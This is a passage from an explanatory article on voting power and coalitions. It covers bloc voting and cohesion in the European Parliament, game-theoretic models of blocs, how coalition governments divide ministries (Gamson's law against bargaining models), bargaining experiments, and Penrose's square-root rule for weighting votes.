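How united a group appears also depends on which votes are recorded. In that period, 61 percent of the Parliament's votes were roll calls, and most of the others were by show of hands. Final votes on legislation have required a roll call since 2009, but for many other votes a group has to request one. Papakostas and colleagues cite research by Nikoleta Yordanova and Monika Mühlböck, who found that requested roll calls tended to concern divisive subjects and so made groups look less united than they were. They also cite Daniel Finke's finding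 that less cohesive groups were more likely to request them.

An average over roll calls also gives the most weight to the subjects with the most amendments. The 2025 budget and Ukraine accounted for 208 of the 516 votes in Political Capital's data. Being divided over Ukraine would lower a group's score far more than being equally divided over a subject with a single vote.

### How few defectors can reverse a result

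In the assembly of 48, 37 and 15, suppose the two smaller groups support a bill unanimously and the largest opposes it. If two members of the 37-seat group then vote no, the result changes from 52–48 to 50–50, and the bill fails. The group still has a Rice index of 89.

More generally, let Y and N be the seats of the groups for and against a proposal. Let d be the number of members on each side who vote with the other side, and a the number who abstain or stay away. The actual margin is

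(Y − N) − 2(d_Y − d_N) − (a_Y − a_N).

Each defector changes the margin by two votes, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it. Defections in opposite directions cancel out, so a bloc count can give the right result even when many members rebel. The count is most reliable when the margin is large. In Political Capital's data, 449 of the 516 votes had a margin of at least 100, so at least 50 members would have had to change sides to overturn any of them. Only 12 had a margin below 10, and one budget amendment passed by a single vote.

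EUmatrix's report on one plenary session in 2026 lets readers check bloc counts against close results. The next table assigns all of each group's July 2025 seats to the side the group took, according to the report. Groups that mostly abstained count for neither side.

| Proposal | Bloc count (for–against) | Actual vote | Same result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A directive on paid, high-quality traineeships | 310–379 | 299–293 | No |
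| Public opposition to trade in seal products | 235–342 | 277–246 | No |
| Report on the European Ombudsman | 273–310 | 233–250 | Yes |
| Border protection as the mission of Frontex, the EU border agency | 379–310 | 290–258 | Yes |
| A €20 billion budget for poor children | 310–294 | 313–270 | Yes |

The bloc count is wrong in two of the five. Neither the small changes in the groups' membership since July 2025 nor the few members without a group could explain this. The report does not give ESN's position on seal products, but ESN had only 27 seats, too few to explain the errors.

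The four groups opposed to the traineeship amendment had 379 members, but only 293 people in the whole chamber voted no. At least 86 members of those groups must have voted yes, abstained or been absent. On seal products, the EPP had 188 seats but cast 123 no votes and 26 yes votes, so it added a net 97 votes to the no side instead of 188. This difference explains about two-thirds of the gap between the bloc count and the actual margin. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, also notes that the EPP can be outvoted when the centre right is divided, as in the January 2026 decision to refer the EU's trade agreement with Mercosur to the European Court of Justice.

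A bloc count can also greatly exaggerate the effect of one member's vote. At the same session, 58 S&D members voted for an amendment about whales and dolphins and 59 voted against it. If one of the 59 had voted yes, the actual margin would have changed by two. In a bloc count, all 136 of the group's seats would have switched sides, changing the margin by 272.

### Why members form blocs

Bloc voting can defeat the majority, but members may still agree to it because a bloc gives them more influence at the expense of everyone else.

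Suppose seven members have one vote each, a proposal needs four votes to pass, and everyone votes yes or no at random. A member is decisive when the other six split three to three, which happens with probability 20/64, or 0.3125.

Now three members agree to follow the majority among themselves and cast all three votes together. Each member decides the bloc's position when the other two disagree, which happens with probability 1/2. The bloc decides the result unless the four outsiders all vote the same way, so it is decisive with probability 14/16. Each member's chance of deciding the result therefore rises to 1/2 × 14/16 = 0.4375. An outsider is now decisive only if the other three outsiders all oppose the bloc, which happens with probability 0.125.

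Three of the outsiders can respond by forming their own bloc. The game becomes [4; 3, 3, 1], in which any two of the three voters win. Each bloc is decisive half the time, so each of its members is decisive with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25.

| Chance for each member of a trio | Other trio votes separately | Other trio forms a bloc |
|---|---|---|
| Own trio votes separately | 0.3125 | 0.125 |
| Own trio forms a bloc | 0.4375 | 0.25 |

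Each trio gains by forming a bloc, whatever the other trio does, but if both form blocs, all six members are worse off than when they started. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, game theory's standard example of individually sensible choices that leave all the players worse off. The seventh member, who joined neither bloc, does very well and is now decisive half the time.

Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, describes nine voters who can form three blocs of three. If they do, each voter's chance of being decisive falls from 0.273 to 0.25. They could all gain by dissolving the blocs, but any three could then gain by forming a new one. Gelman conjectures that blocs are unstable for this reason, even if nobody's preferences change.

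Under random voting, blocs cannot give members a higher average chance of being decisive than individual voting does. A member's success rate rises in step with the chance of being decisive, so average power is highest when the larger side always wins, because the most members then get their way. With seven members and one bloc of three, the smaller side wins in 24 of the 128 possible divisions. With two such blocs, it wins in 12. The members' average loss of power comes entirely from these divisions, in which the smaller side wins as it did when the bill passed with 27 supporters.

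A bloc should not be too large, because each member has less influence inside a larger bloc. Gelman calculates that if everyone else votes separately, the best size for a bloc in an assembly of n members is about 1.4√n. In an assembly of 100, that is about 14 members. Each of them is decisive about 18 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent if there were no bloc.

### When every member of a bloc gains

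Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Annexations and Alliances*, give more general conditions. They distinguish a voluntary bloc from an annexation, in which one voter takes over another's votes, as when a shareholder buys more shares. An annexation only has to benefit the buyer. A voluntary bloc has to benefit all its members, and each of them influences the result only through the bloc. Under random voting, a member's power is therefore

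(chance of deciding the bloc's position) × (bloc's chance of deciding the result).

The first factor depends on the bloc's internal rule. If the three members in the earlier example had to agree unanimously before the bloc could vote yes, each would decide the bloc's position only a quarter of the time. Each member's power would then be 1/4 × 7/8, or about 0.22, which is less than they would have had voting separately.

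Forming a bloc of two can never make both members more powerful. The bloc's chance of being decisive is the sum of the chances the two members had when voting separately. If they have an equal say in the bloc, each gets the average of those two chances, so at least one of them gains nothing. If one member controls the bloc, the other has no power.

If a bloc has three members, two equally powerful and the third no more powerful than they are, deciding by majority inside the bloc never makes any of them worse off. All three gain power unless merging the other two would leave the third a null player. That exception applies in [4; 2, 1, 1, 1]. If the three voters with weight 1 form a bloc, each has a power of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, the same as before.

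Felsenthal and Machover apply this to the proposed bloc of Italy, Spain, Greece and Portugal in the EU Council, which Garrett and Tsebelis had thought irrational. If the bloc needed three of its four members to agree, each would be decisive with probability 0.133, more than even Italy's original 0.113. A bloc of Germany, the Netherlands and Luxembourg would have slightly more power (0.1975) than the three countries combined (0.1951), but no internal rule could divide it so that none of them lost influence. To avoid a loss, Germany would need to decide the bloc's position more than half the time and the Netherlands more than a quarter, while Luxembourg kept some influence, which no rule for three voters allows.

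These results assume random voting, so they are a weak explanation of political parties. A member has influence inside a bloc only if the others are sometimes evenly divided. Gelman shows that three equal voters all benefit from forming a bloc if each one's chance of voting yes is between about 0.21 and 0.79, but a large group of like-minded voters gains nothing. Members of a party are usually like-minded. Many parties have also lasted for decades, which does not fit the constant reshuffling that Gelman expects.

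Members who mostly agree can still benefit from discipline if they care about winning rather than being decisive. Suppose a party has 52 of 100 seats, and 49 of its members want a bill that everybody else in the chamber opposes. Without discipline, the bill fails 49 to 51; with discipline, it passes 52 to 48. The three dissenters lose this time, but they may be in the party's majority on the next bill. A member who is usually in the party's minority has much less reason to stay.

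The European Parliament's history is consistent with this. Papakostas and colleagues cite work by Simon Hix and others, who found that the Parliament's groups became more cohesive between 1979 and 2004 as it gained more power over legislation, even though enlargement made the groups more diverse.

### Predicting results from group positions

Some models of parliaments assume that parties vote as blocs. Millar-Sáez, Ormazábal and Astudillo (2026), in *Parliamentary Efficiency under Majority and Supermajority Rules*, simulate a chamber of 1,000 members with two parties and a number of independents. Party members support any proposal from their own party and judge all others by their party's central position, while independents decide for themselves. On average, a quarter of the independents support a proposal. A party with 60 percent of the party members can pass bills alone if there are at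 most 165 independents, and with average independent support if there are at most 282.

Other researchers try to predict real votes. Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026), in *Digital Pantheon*, report that an earlier system, in which language models play individual legislators, reached 91.8 percent accuracy on roll-call votes. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, simulated 47 important votes from 2024, with 27,770 individual decisions by 710 members. They gave a language model each member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and group, along with anonymised speeches from the debate, and asked it to vote yes, no or abstain. Their best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.793 on the weighted F1 measure, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, compared with 0.666 for always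 predicting yes.

| Group | Best model | Always yes |
|---|---|---|
| S&D | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Renew | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Greens/EFA | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| EPP | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| The Left | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| ECR | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Identity and Democracy (radical right) | 0.53 | 0.14 |

The model's high scores for S&D and Renew show little skill, because those groups nearly always voted yes. It improved on the simple guess by the widest margin for ECR and Identity and Democracy, but its predictions for them were still poor. It almost never predicted abstentions, which are common among members whose national party and European group disagree.

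Kreutner and colleagues then took the majority of the predicted votes in each group as the group's position, which was correct 86 percent of the time. They did not evaluate a seat-weighted forecast of whether each proposal would pass. That would have been an easy test because 77 percent of the individual votes were in favour, though close votes would be harder to predict. On traineeships and seal products, a model that predicted every group's position correctly would still have got the result wrong if it had counted all of each group's seats towards that position.

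## Do real outcomes follow seats or pivotal positions?

A power index is harder to check than a bloc count, which can be compared with the vote it forecasts, because nobody observes power directly. Political scientists look instead at what powerful parties ought to get, such as places in government, ministries, money and policies they like. If these follow seat shares, the indices add little to a count of seats, but a small party can do as well as a large one if what it gets depends on its pivotal position.

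### What the theories predict

In 1961 the sociologist William Gamson proposed that coalition members expect to divide the rewards in proportion to the resources each brings. In a parliament those resources are seats, and researchers now call the pattern *Gamson's law*. If parties with 48 and 15 percent of the seats form a government, the first should get 76 percent of the ministries (48/63).

Suppose the third party in that parliament has 37 percent. Any two parties can then govern, so bargaining theories treat all three alike. The theories differ on how large a share goes to the *formateur*, the party that puts the government together. In a 1999 model by Massimo Morelli, parties state what they want in return for joining, and two partners with equal alternatives get half each. In the Baron–Ferejohn model, the formateur offers its partner one-third and keeps the rest.

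| Government | Formateur's share: Gamson | Morelli | Baron–Ferejohn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48-percent party leads, 15-percent party joins | 76% | 50% | 67% |
| 15-percent party leads, 48-percent party joins | 24% | 50% | 67% |

The gap between Gamson's law and the Baron–Ferejohn model is much wider in the second row, but small parties rarely lead governments.

*Voting Weights and Formateur Advantages in the Formation of Coalition Governments* (Ansolabehere, Snyder and colleagues, 2003) extends the comparison to larger parliaments. It replaces each party's seats with its *minimal weight*, using the smallest whole numbers that keep the same coalitions winning. Parties with 6, 5, 5 and 1 seats have minimal weights of 1, 1, 1 and 0. Those in the New Zealand House have minimal weights of 11, 10, 6, 5, 4, 2 and 2, which total 40.

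A party with a minimal weight of 2 can do the same job in a coalition as two parties with a weight of 1, so competition should make it cost the formateur as much as both together. Let mᵢ be party i's minimal weight, M the total and c the price of a unit of weight. A partner then gets a share cmᵢ/M of the ministries. If M is odd, the smallest majority is (M + 1)/2, and formateur j keeps

1 − c(M + 1)/(2M) + cmⱼ/M.

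In the Baron–Ferejohn model c is 1, and in Morelli's it is 2M/(M + 1), which is close to 2 if M is large. The formula is exact only if all minimal winning coalitions have the same total minimal weight. In *Legislative Bargaining under Weighted Voting*, Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere (2005) derive the related result that, before anyone knows who the formateur will be, a party can usually expect a share of the prize in proportion to its weight. Low-weight parties may expect more if there are many high-weight ones.

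Policy provides a separate test of the rival accounts. In the public transport example, the parties with 48, 37 and 15 percent of the seats wanted the government to pay 0, 100 and 40 percent of the costs, respectively. If the first and third parties govern together, the accounts predict the following:

| What policy follows | Share of costs the government pays |
|---|---|
| Mean of the governing parties, weighted by seats | 9.5% |
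| Mean of the governing parties, weighted equally | 20% |
| Median party in parliament | 40% |
| Mean of the whole parliament, weighted by seats | 43% |
| Party of the transport minister | 0% or 40% |

### How governments divide their ministries

Browne and Franklin made the first systematic test of Gamson's law on real governments in 1973, according to *Refining Gamson*. They and later researchers found that a party's share of the ministries closely followed its share of the government's seats, with a small bias in favour of small parties. The formateur seemed to get few or no extra ministries.

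One possible explanation was that formateurs took fewer ministries but better ones. Paul Warwick and James Druckman tested this in 2001 with data from 12 European countries between 1946 and 1989, and found a formateur advantage when they weighted each ministry by its importance. In 2006 they concluded that Gamson's law still deserved to be called a law but badly needed a theory to explain it, and they named its conflict with bargaining models the "portfolio allocation paradox". According to Rasch (2023), later research shows that accounting for the importance of ministries or for bargaining power changes the pattern at most marginally.

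Ansolabehere and colleagues reached a different conclusion from similar data. They studied coalition governments in 14 countries, Australia and 13 in Europe, from 1946 to 2001. With one observation for each party in each government, they had 682 observations. They estimated

Yᵢ = β₀ + β₁Fᵢ + β₂mᵢ/M,

where Yᵢ is party i's share of the ministries and Fᵢ is 1 for the formateur and 0 for its partners.

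The slope β₂ was 1.12, close to the value predicted by the Baron–Ferejohn model and far from the value predicted by Morelli's. The formateur bonus β₁ was 0.15. An average government had 15 ministries, so the formateur got about two more than a partner of the same weight would have. Counting the prime minister's job as three ministries changed the slope to 0.98 and the bonus to 0.25.

The Baron–Ferejohn model also fails this test, because it predicts a bonus of about 0.45, three times the estimate. The estimated bonus also implies a slope of 1.55 per unit of weight, but the estimated slope is 1.12. The constant β₀ should be zero but was 0.07, or about one ministry. Ansolabehere and colleagues suggest that each partner may get one ministry for fairness before the bargaining starts, or that formateurs give partners more than they need to because they can't divide a ministry.

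In 36 of the governments, the parliament had three parties of equal minimal weight. The formateur got 63 percent of the ministries on average, or 68 percent when the prime minister's post is given extra value. This is close to the Baron–Ferejohn figure of 67 percent and significantly different from 50 percent, so Ansolabehere and colleagues reject Gamson's law for these cases.

They reject proportionality to minimal weights, which is Morelli's prediction. Gamson's law uses seats instead. In these parliaments the three parties had 44, 39 and 12 percent of the seats on average. With these averages, Gamson's law would give the leading party 53 percent in a government of the two largest parties and 79 percent in a government of the largest and smallest. If two in five governments were of the second kind, the leading party's average would be 63 percent, which is what the study found. The average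 alone therefore cannot rule out division by seats.

### Why the two results differ

Ansolabehere and colleagues changed the earlier method by measuring a party's size as a share of the whole parliament instead of the government, and by using minimal weights instead of seats. They also ran the regression with only the first change, which shows how much the second one adds.

| Measure of a party's size | Slope | Formateur bonus | Bonus if the prime minister counts as three | Variance explained (R²) |
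|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the government's seats | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 87% |
| Share of parliament's seats | 1.09 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 78% |
| Share of parliament's minimal weights | 1.12 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 72% |

Made in this order, each change accounts for roughly half of the increase in the formateur bonus, but each also worsens the fit. Minimal weights explain less of the variation than seats do, even when both are shares of parliament. The case for using minimal weights here is theoretical, and these data do not show that they predict ministries better than seats do.

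The first change can also produce a formateur bonus where none exists. Consider three hypothetical governments, whose two partners hold 40 and 11, 30 and 25, and 30 and 10 percent of parliament's seats. The larger partner leads each government, and all three divide their ministries exactly by Gamson's law. A regression on shares of parliament would still find a formateur bonus of 12 percentage points. A party with 30 percent of parliament gets 55 percent of the ministries in the second government and 75 percent in the third, where its partner is smaller. The regression doesn't account for the partner's size, so it underestimates the effect of seats and attributes the rest to the formateur's role.

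This makes a bonus of 7 or 15 points weak evidence against Gamson's law. To check that they weren't just measuring the advantage of being the largest party in parliament, Ansolabehere and colleagues left out every government that the largest party had led, and the bonus was still 14 points. But a formateur that isn't the largest party in parliament can still be larger than its coalition partners.

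The two regressions can be hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose National led a government with ACT, New Zealand First and Opportunity. The table compares the theories' predictions for this government with those from each regression's estimated coefficients.

| Party | Gamson's law | Baron–Ferejohn (c = 1) | Regression on the government's seats | Regression on minimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
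| National | 56% | 73% | 53% | 53% |
| ACT | 18% | 13% | 22% | 21% |
| New Zealand First | 17% | 10% | 21% | 18% |
| Opportunity | 10% | 5% | 16% | 13% |

Both regressions predict 53 percent for National, but they differ on whether formateurs get a bonus. In the first, almost all of the 53 percent comes from National's seats, while in the second, 15 points come from leading the government. A case like this can't separate the two explanations because seats and minimal weights are too closely related. Across the parties in the governments Ansolabehere and colleagues studied, one explains 78 percent of the variation in the other.

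The regressions' predictions add up to 112 and 105 percent because an ordinary regression treats each party's share as a separate number. *Refining Gamson* instead uses a log-ratio transformation, which works with the ratios between the partners' shares and so reflects that one party's gain is another's loss.

Gary Cox proposed in 2021 that Gamson's law might follow from bargaining after all, if parties are not the only bargainers. In Cox's model, nobody has a built-in advantage in the negotiations, and anyone who could deprive the coalition of its majority must be included, which can mean factions or single members. The model predicts that parties get ministries mostly in proportion to their seats, with a small bias toward small parties, as in the data. Intuitively, seats matter in this model because individual members can hold out for a share, so a party with more members has more claims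 to satisfy.

### Who gets into government

A party must enter the government before it can get any ministries, and seats clearly matter at this stage. In the 36 cases with three equally powerful parties, the largest party led the government 26 times, the second largest nine times and the smallest once. If voting power alone decided who led, each would have led about 12 times. Ansolabehere and colleagues suspect that a custom of letting large parties try first to form a government may have developed because voters find it easier to hold a large party to account.

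Across all the parliaments studied, the largest party was more likely to lead than its seats or minimal weight alone would suggest. The party that had led the previous government also had an advantage. A large party can therefore gain from its size even if partners are rewarded according to minimal weight, because it leads more often and formateurs may get a bonus.

Samoilova's master's thesis at the University of Tartu, *Beyond Seat Share* (2026), tests whether power indices help predict which parties enter government. The data cover 626 elections in 37 democracies between 1945 and 2023, with 4,939 observations, each of one party after one election. Samoilova left out elections that gave one party a majority, since every other party would then be a null player.

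The thesis starts with a model that uses only seat share, then adds one index at a time. The Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices improved the predictions on all four statistical criteria Samoilova used, both for the first government after an election and for any government before the next one. The Deegan–Packel and Holler indices did not consistently help. Both count only minimal winning coalitions, while many real governments include more parties than they need or lack a majority.

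This design can separate seats from power better than a comparison of two single-measure models, because it tests what an index adds once seat share is known. The result supports using an index alongside seat share, but gives less support to Samoilova's stronger conclusion that an index is the better measure. The thesis covers who enters government, so it doesn't settle how the ministries are then divided.

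### Changing the votes without changing the game

In an experiment, unlike in a real parliament, researchers can change how many votes each player has while keeping the same list of winning coalitions. If the players' earnings then change, the number of votes matters in itself.

In *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining* (2003), Frechette, Kagel and Morelli had groups of three students divide $30. In some sessions each student had 33 votes, and in others two had 45 and one had 9. A proposal needed a majority of the 99 votes, so any two students could pass one in both versions. Every student submitted a proposal, the computer chose one at random, and the group voted on it. If it failed, the process started again. Each session had ten such elections for money, with different groups each time, and students were paid for one of them. Some students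 came back for a second session, which allowed a comparison between experienced and inexperienced players.

Gamson's law predicts that the player with 9 votes will always be in the winning coalition, because it is the cheapest partner. A player with 45 votes would get 45/54 of the $30, or $25, and the player with 9 votes would get $5. The Baron–Ferejohn model predicts $20 for the proposer and $10 for the partner, however many votes each has.

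In the sessions with equal chances of proposing, inexperienced players with 45 votes asked for 53 percent of the money on average, and those with 9 votes asked for 48 percent. With experience, the players with 9 votes raised their average to 52 percent, while those with 45 votes stayed at 53 percent. This is strong evidence against the idea that the money is divided in proportion to votes, because the players differed only in their number of votes.

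However, the proposer's advantage was much smaller than the Baron–Ferejohn model predicts. In accepted proposals, proposers took between 49 and 55 percent on average, depending on the session. Players rejected almost every offer below $10, and offers between $10 and $14 often failed too. Frechette and colleagues calculated that, given how people voted, a proposer would do best by offering the partner 45 to 50 percent. Proposers came close to earning the most they could from partners who rejected offers the theory says they should accept.

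In a third version, a player's chance of proposing was proportional to its votes. Each player with 45 votes then proposed five times as often as the player with 9. The model predicts that large players will usually choose the small one as a partner, since it will rarely get to propose if bargaining continues. Experienced large players included the small player in 77 percent of their proposals and the other large player in 47 percent. (Some proposals gave money to both.)

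Under this version, data can also appear to support Gamson's law when it is false. Frechette and colleagues simulated players who followed the Baron–Ferejohn model exactly, with chances of proposing that matched their votes, and then ran a regression like those used for real governments. A player's share of the money rose by 0.40 for each unit increase in its share of the coalition's votes, although votes had no effect on what a proposer kept or a partner received.

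The slope of money share against vote share comes from who proposes to whom. In most coalitions with unequal votes, a player with 45 votes proposed and the player with 9 joined. The proposer had 83 percent of the coalition's votes and got 67 percent of the money, while the other player had 17 percent of the votes and got 33 percent. A line through these two points has a slope of 0.5. The few coalitions that the small player proposed lower the slope, because in those the player with fewer votes kept more of the money.

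Regressions on real governments can therefore show a formateur bonus even when ministries follow seats, or an effect of seats even when only the formateur's role matters. But the simulation doesn't account for all the evidence for Gamson's law. The slope for real governments is 0.79, nearly twice as steep as in the simulation, and the fit is closer. Frechette and colleagues think this is because most European parliaments have many parties, and seats approximate bargaining power better with many parties than with three.

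### Experience and larger groups

In *Enlargement and the Balance of Power*, Montero, Sefton and Zhang (2005) let players bargain more freely. Anyone could make a proposal at any time, change it, or support someone else's, and the first proposal to get enough votes took effect. The 160 students played ten rounds in groups of three or four, with each group dividing 120 points per round. One player had three votes and two players had two each. In one version, a fourth player had one vote.

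| Game | Nucleolus | Shapley–Shubik | Share of votes | Average earnings, all rounds | Last four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [5; 3, 2, 2] | 120 | 80 | 51 | 80.6 | 91.1 |
| [4; 3, 2, 2] | 40 | 40 | 51 | 46.2 | 47.2 |
| [5; 3, 2, 2, 1] | 40 | 50 | 45 | 59.7 | 68.9 |

*Points for the player with three votes: three predictions, then actual earnings.*

Each of the first three players has the same number of votes in all three games, but the largest player's earnings in the last four rounds range from 47 to 91. Raising the quota from four to five gave that player a veto and nearly doubled its earnings, whereas a rule based on votes alone would predict no change.

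The second game is the best test of whether extra votes help when they bring no extra power. Over all ten rounds, the player with three votes earned 9.3 points more than the average of the other two, a statistically significant difference. In the last four rounds the gap was 10.8 points, but it was no longer statistically significant because the test covered fewer rounds. Since the gap did not shrink, the loss of significance is not evidence of learning.

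The extra vote may not explain the gap. The two players with two votes differed only in their identification numbers, 2 and 3, yet player 2 joined two-person coalitions with an equal split of the points more than twice as often as player 3. Player 1, with three votes, did not earn significantly more than player 2. Players may have tended to choose partners from the top of the list.

No index predicted the amounts well. In the third game, the nucleolus gives the player with three votes the same value as the players with two, but in the last four rounds the player with three votes earned 68.9 points and those with two earned 25.1 each. The new member, with one vote, earned less than one point. The Shapley–Shubik index came closer than the nucleolus here, although the bargaining argument for the nucleolus is attractive in theory.

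A likely reason is that people prefer small coalitions. The largest player needs only one partner, so an equal split gives each of them 60 points. The other three can win without the largest player only if they all agree, and an equal split then gives each of them 40. This three-player coalition formed in 8 of 160 games. When the largest player won with one partner, it got about 69 points, compared with about 60 in the second game, where its partner had better alternatives.

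The results do support the indices' predictions about the direction of change. When the fourth player joins the first game, the largest player loses its veto and the players with two votes gain, even though the group is larger. In the last four rounds, the two-vote players earned 14.4 points each without the new member and 25.1 with it. This is the paradox of new members, observed with real money at stake. *The Paradox of New Members* (Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton, 2007) repeated the three games under Baron–Ferejohn rules, with randomly chosen proposals, and found the paradox again.

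In *Power illusion in coalitional bargaining*, Maaser, Paetzel and Traub (2019) studied groups of five, varying the players' numbers of votes while holding their real power constant. Players at first responded to differences in votes that should not have mattered, but these effects became small or disappeared with experience. Players took longer to adjust in more complex settings, and giving them a break made them learn faster.

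In the conference version two years earlier, Maaser, Traub and Paetzel (2017) instead emphasized "strong evidence" that people confuse votes with power, and advised designers of weighted voting systems to pay attention to this confusion. Both conclusions could be right. Party leaders negotiate a government only every few years, and a game with seven parties is much more complex than one with three, so they may have few chances to unlearn the illusion. But they also have advisers, plenty of time and far more at stake than students do.

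The timing of commitments could also explain why real governments divide ministries more proportionally than theory predicts. *Commitment timing in coalitional bargaining* (Kamm and Siegenthaler, 2022) examines when parties commit to a coalition. A pivotal party can demand a large share of the ministries only while it can still choose other partners. If parties announce their coalition first and divide the ministries later, its threat to leave is much weaker, and the parties can more easily agree on a simple rule such as proportionality.

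### Whose policies do governments adopt?

Only one party can hold a given ministry, but every coalition partner has to accept the government's policy, so evidence about how parties divide ministries doesn't necessarily apply to policy.

*Coalition policy in multiparty governments* compares governments' policy positions with those of their member parties, using the Comparative Manifesto Project, which derives positions from the content of election programmes. The results are consistent with coalition partners having equal influence, not influence proportional to their seats, so a small party far from its partners pulls policy as strongly as a large party in the same position would. The study also finds moderate evidence that a party's influence depends on whether it is the formateur and how close it is to the median. It repeats the analysis with data on the election pledges that governments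 carried out.

In the transport example, the government would pay 20 percent of the costs if the partners had equal influence, about twice the 9.5 percent under the seat-weighted mean. The test works best in coalitions like this one, where the partners differ in both size and position. If two partners have the same number of seats or want the same policy, the two means are equal.

Equal influence makes sense if each partner can bring down the government. All of them must then agree, so both the Penrose–Banzhaf measure and the Shapley–Shubik index assign them equal power. But many governments include parties they don't need for a majority, and those parties' equal influence would have to come from the coalition agreement or a sense of fairness.

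In 2014, Lanny Martin and Georg Vanberg tested who controls policy by following government bills through three European parliaments. If ministers controlled policy in their own areas, a bill would become law much as the minister drafted it. If the median party controlled policy, parliament would change a draft more the further it was from that party's position. Martin and Vanberg found that the changes fitted a compromise among the governing parties better than either account.

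The study represented the compromise by a seat-weighted mean of the partners' positions, so it is good evidence against control by the minister or the median party, but weaker evidence of how much each partner counts. In the transport example, both 9.5 and 20 percent are compromises, and a minister's draft at 0 would have to move in the same direction to reach either.

The best-known comparison of forecasting models uses decisions of the European Union from around 2000, when it had 15 members. Robert Thomson and colleagues published it in 2006 in *The European Union Decides*. Experts placed each country, the European Commission and the European Parliament on a scale from 0 to 100 for each disputed issue. They also estimated how much each one cared about it, which researchers call *salience*. One of the simplest models predicted the outcome as

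Σ pᵢsᵢxᵢ / Σ pᵢsᵢ,

where xᵢ is an actor's position, sᵢ its salience and pᵢ its power. A country with half as much power as another has the same effect on the result if it cares twice as much.

This mean did well compared with much more complicated models. Models of bargaining and compromise generally came closer to the actual decisions than models that followed the formal steps of the procedure, in which one actor proposes and others accept or reject. Christopher Achen, who took part in the project, suggested that the weighted mean does well because it is close to the *Nash bargaining solution*, the outcome that maximises the product of all the participants' gains, if everyone would be much worse off without an agreement. The Council usually negotiates until nearly everyone agrees, which fits this explanation.

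The result supports averaging over a contest for the pivotal position, but it can't show whether the average should be weighted by votes or power. The model used each country's Shapley–Shubik index as its pᵢ, and under the Council's rule, [62; 10, 10, 10, 10, 8, 5, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 2], the index was almost the same as the country's share of the votes. Germany had 11.5 percent of the votes and an index of 11.7 percent, and Luxembourg had 2.3 and 2.1 percent. If two countries at opposite ends of the scale each gained or lost 0.2 percentage points of weight, the forecast would move by less than half a point out of 100, far less than the uncertainty in the experts' estimates of where each country stood.

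## What weights should groups have?

Around 2000, Germany had ten votes in the EU's Council and Luxembourg had two, although Germany had nearly 200 times as many people. Whether those weights were fair depends on their purpose. If the aim is to give every person represented the same influence, the right weights depend on how many people each group has and how alike their opinions are. If the aim is to give people as much as possible of what they want, the weights depend on how much they stand to gain or lose. If the aim is to give the council its best chance of reaching a correct answer, they depend on how often each group is right.

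### Equal influence for each person

Suppose several groups each send one delegate to a council. The members of each group vote on every proposal, and their delegate follows the majority. A person's vote changes the council's decision only if it decides the group's position and the delegate's vote decides the outcome in the council. If the groups vote independently, the chance of this is the product of the chances of those two events.

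Penrose calculated a person's chance of deciding the group's position by assuming that everyone votes yes or no at random. In a group of n = 2k + 1 people, one person is decisive if the other 2k split evenly, which happens with probability

(2k)! / (k! × k! × 2²ᵏ).

Stirling's formula, k! ≈ √(2πk) (k/e)ᵏ, reduces this to 1/√(πk). Since k is about n/2, the chance is roughly √(2/(πn)).

The chance that one person's vote decides the group's position is about 1 in 125 in a group of 10,000 people and about 1 in 1,250 in a group of a million. Each person in the larger group has a tenth as much influence over its position, even though the group is a hundred times as large, so its delegate needs ten times as much power to make up for it. In general, Penrose's *square-root rule* says that people have equal influence if each delegate's Penrose–Banzhaf measure is proportional to √n, where n is the number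 of people in the delegate's group.

The result changes if members of a group tend to think alike. Suppose that each group votes as in Straffin's model, with one probability p of voting yes for all its members, and that p varies independently from group to group. Every number of yes votes among the other 2k members is then equally likely, so the chance of an even split is

1/(2k + 1) = 1/n.

A person in a group of a million is decisive once in a million votes, so equal influence requires a group's power to be proportional to its size, n. In large groups, the chance of being decisive is proportional to 1/n for any distribution of p whose density is smooth and positive around ½.

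Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2017), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, also concluded that a group's voting power should be proportional to its size when the choice is on a scale, such as a tax rate. In their model, each delegate takes the position of the group's median member, and the council adopts the weighted median of the delegates' positions. Before anyone's position is known, each member of a group of n people has a 1/n chance of being its median. If opinions are correlated within groups but independent between them, the chance that a group's position prevails is approximately its delegate's Shapley–Shubik index, φ. Each member's chance of getting exactly the preferred policy is then about φ/n, so φ should be proportional to n to give members of all groups the same chance. Napel calls this the *linear rule*.

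Here too, the best weights depend on how correlated opinions are within groups. If everyone's position were an independent draw from the same distribution, the medians of large groups would nearly always lie close to the centre of opinion, while those of small groups would vary more. Large groups would therefore prevail more often than their weights suggest, and square-root weights would be about right. But as populations grow, this random variation shrinks while lasting differences between groups remain. With millions of people, even slight differences make the linear rule better. Napel adds that such differences help to explain why groups of unequal size exist, because without them the boundaries could be redrawn to make the groups equal.

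### The square-root rule and real elections

The assumption of random voting can be tested against election results. If people voted randomly, the yes share in a group of n voters would have a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), or 0.05 percentage points for a million voters. The winner of a two-candidate election of that size would almost never lead by more than 0.3 points.

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, compared this pattern with US and European elections. Almost no large election is decided by one vote, so they estimated the chance of a decisive vote from how often results were close. Large electorates had far fewer close results than random voting would produce, and the estimated chance fell roughly in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. Gelman and his co-authors concluded that weights proportional to population are basically fair and that the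 square-root rule gives people in large places too little weight.

Defenders of the rule can argue that a constitution should not depend on how people currently vote, as Felsenthal and Machover, and also Leech, did in answering critics of the power indices. Napel similarly writes that the strength of the case for the rule depends on how far one believes in independent voting or, on principle, "chooses to believe" in it. Someone drafting a constitution might want to treat citizens as individuals who make up their own minds, regardless of the election data.

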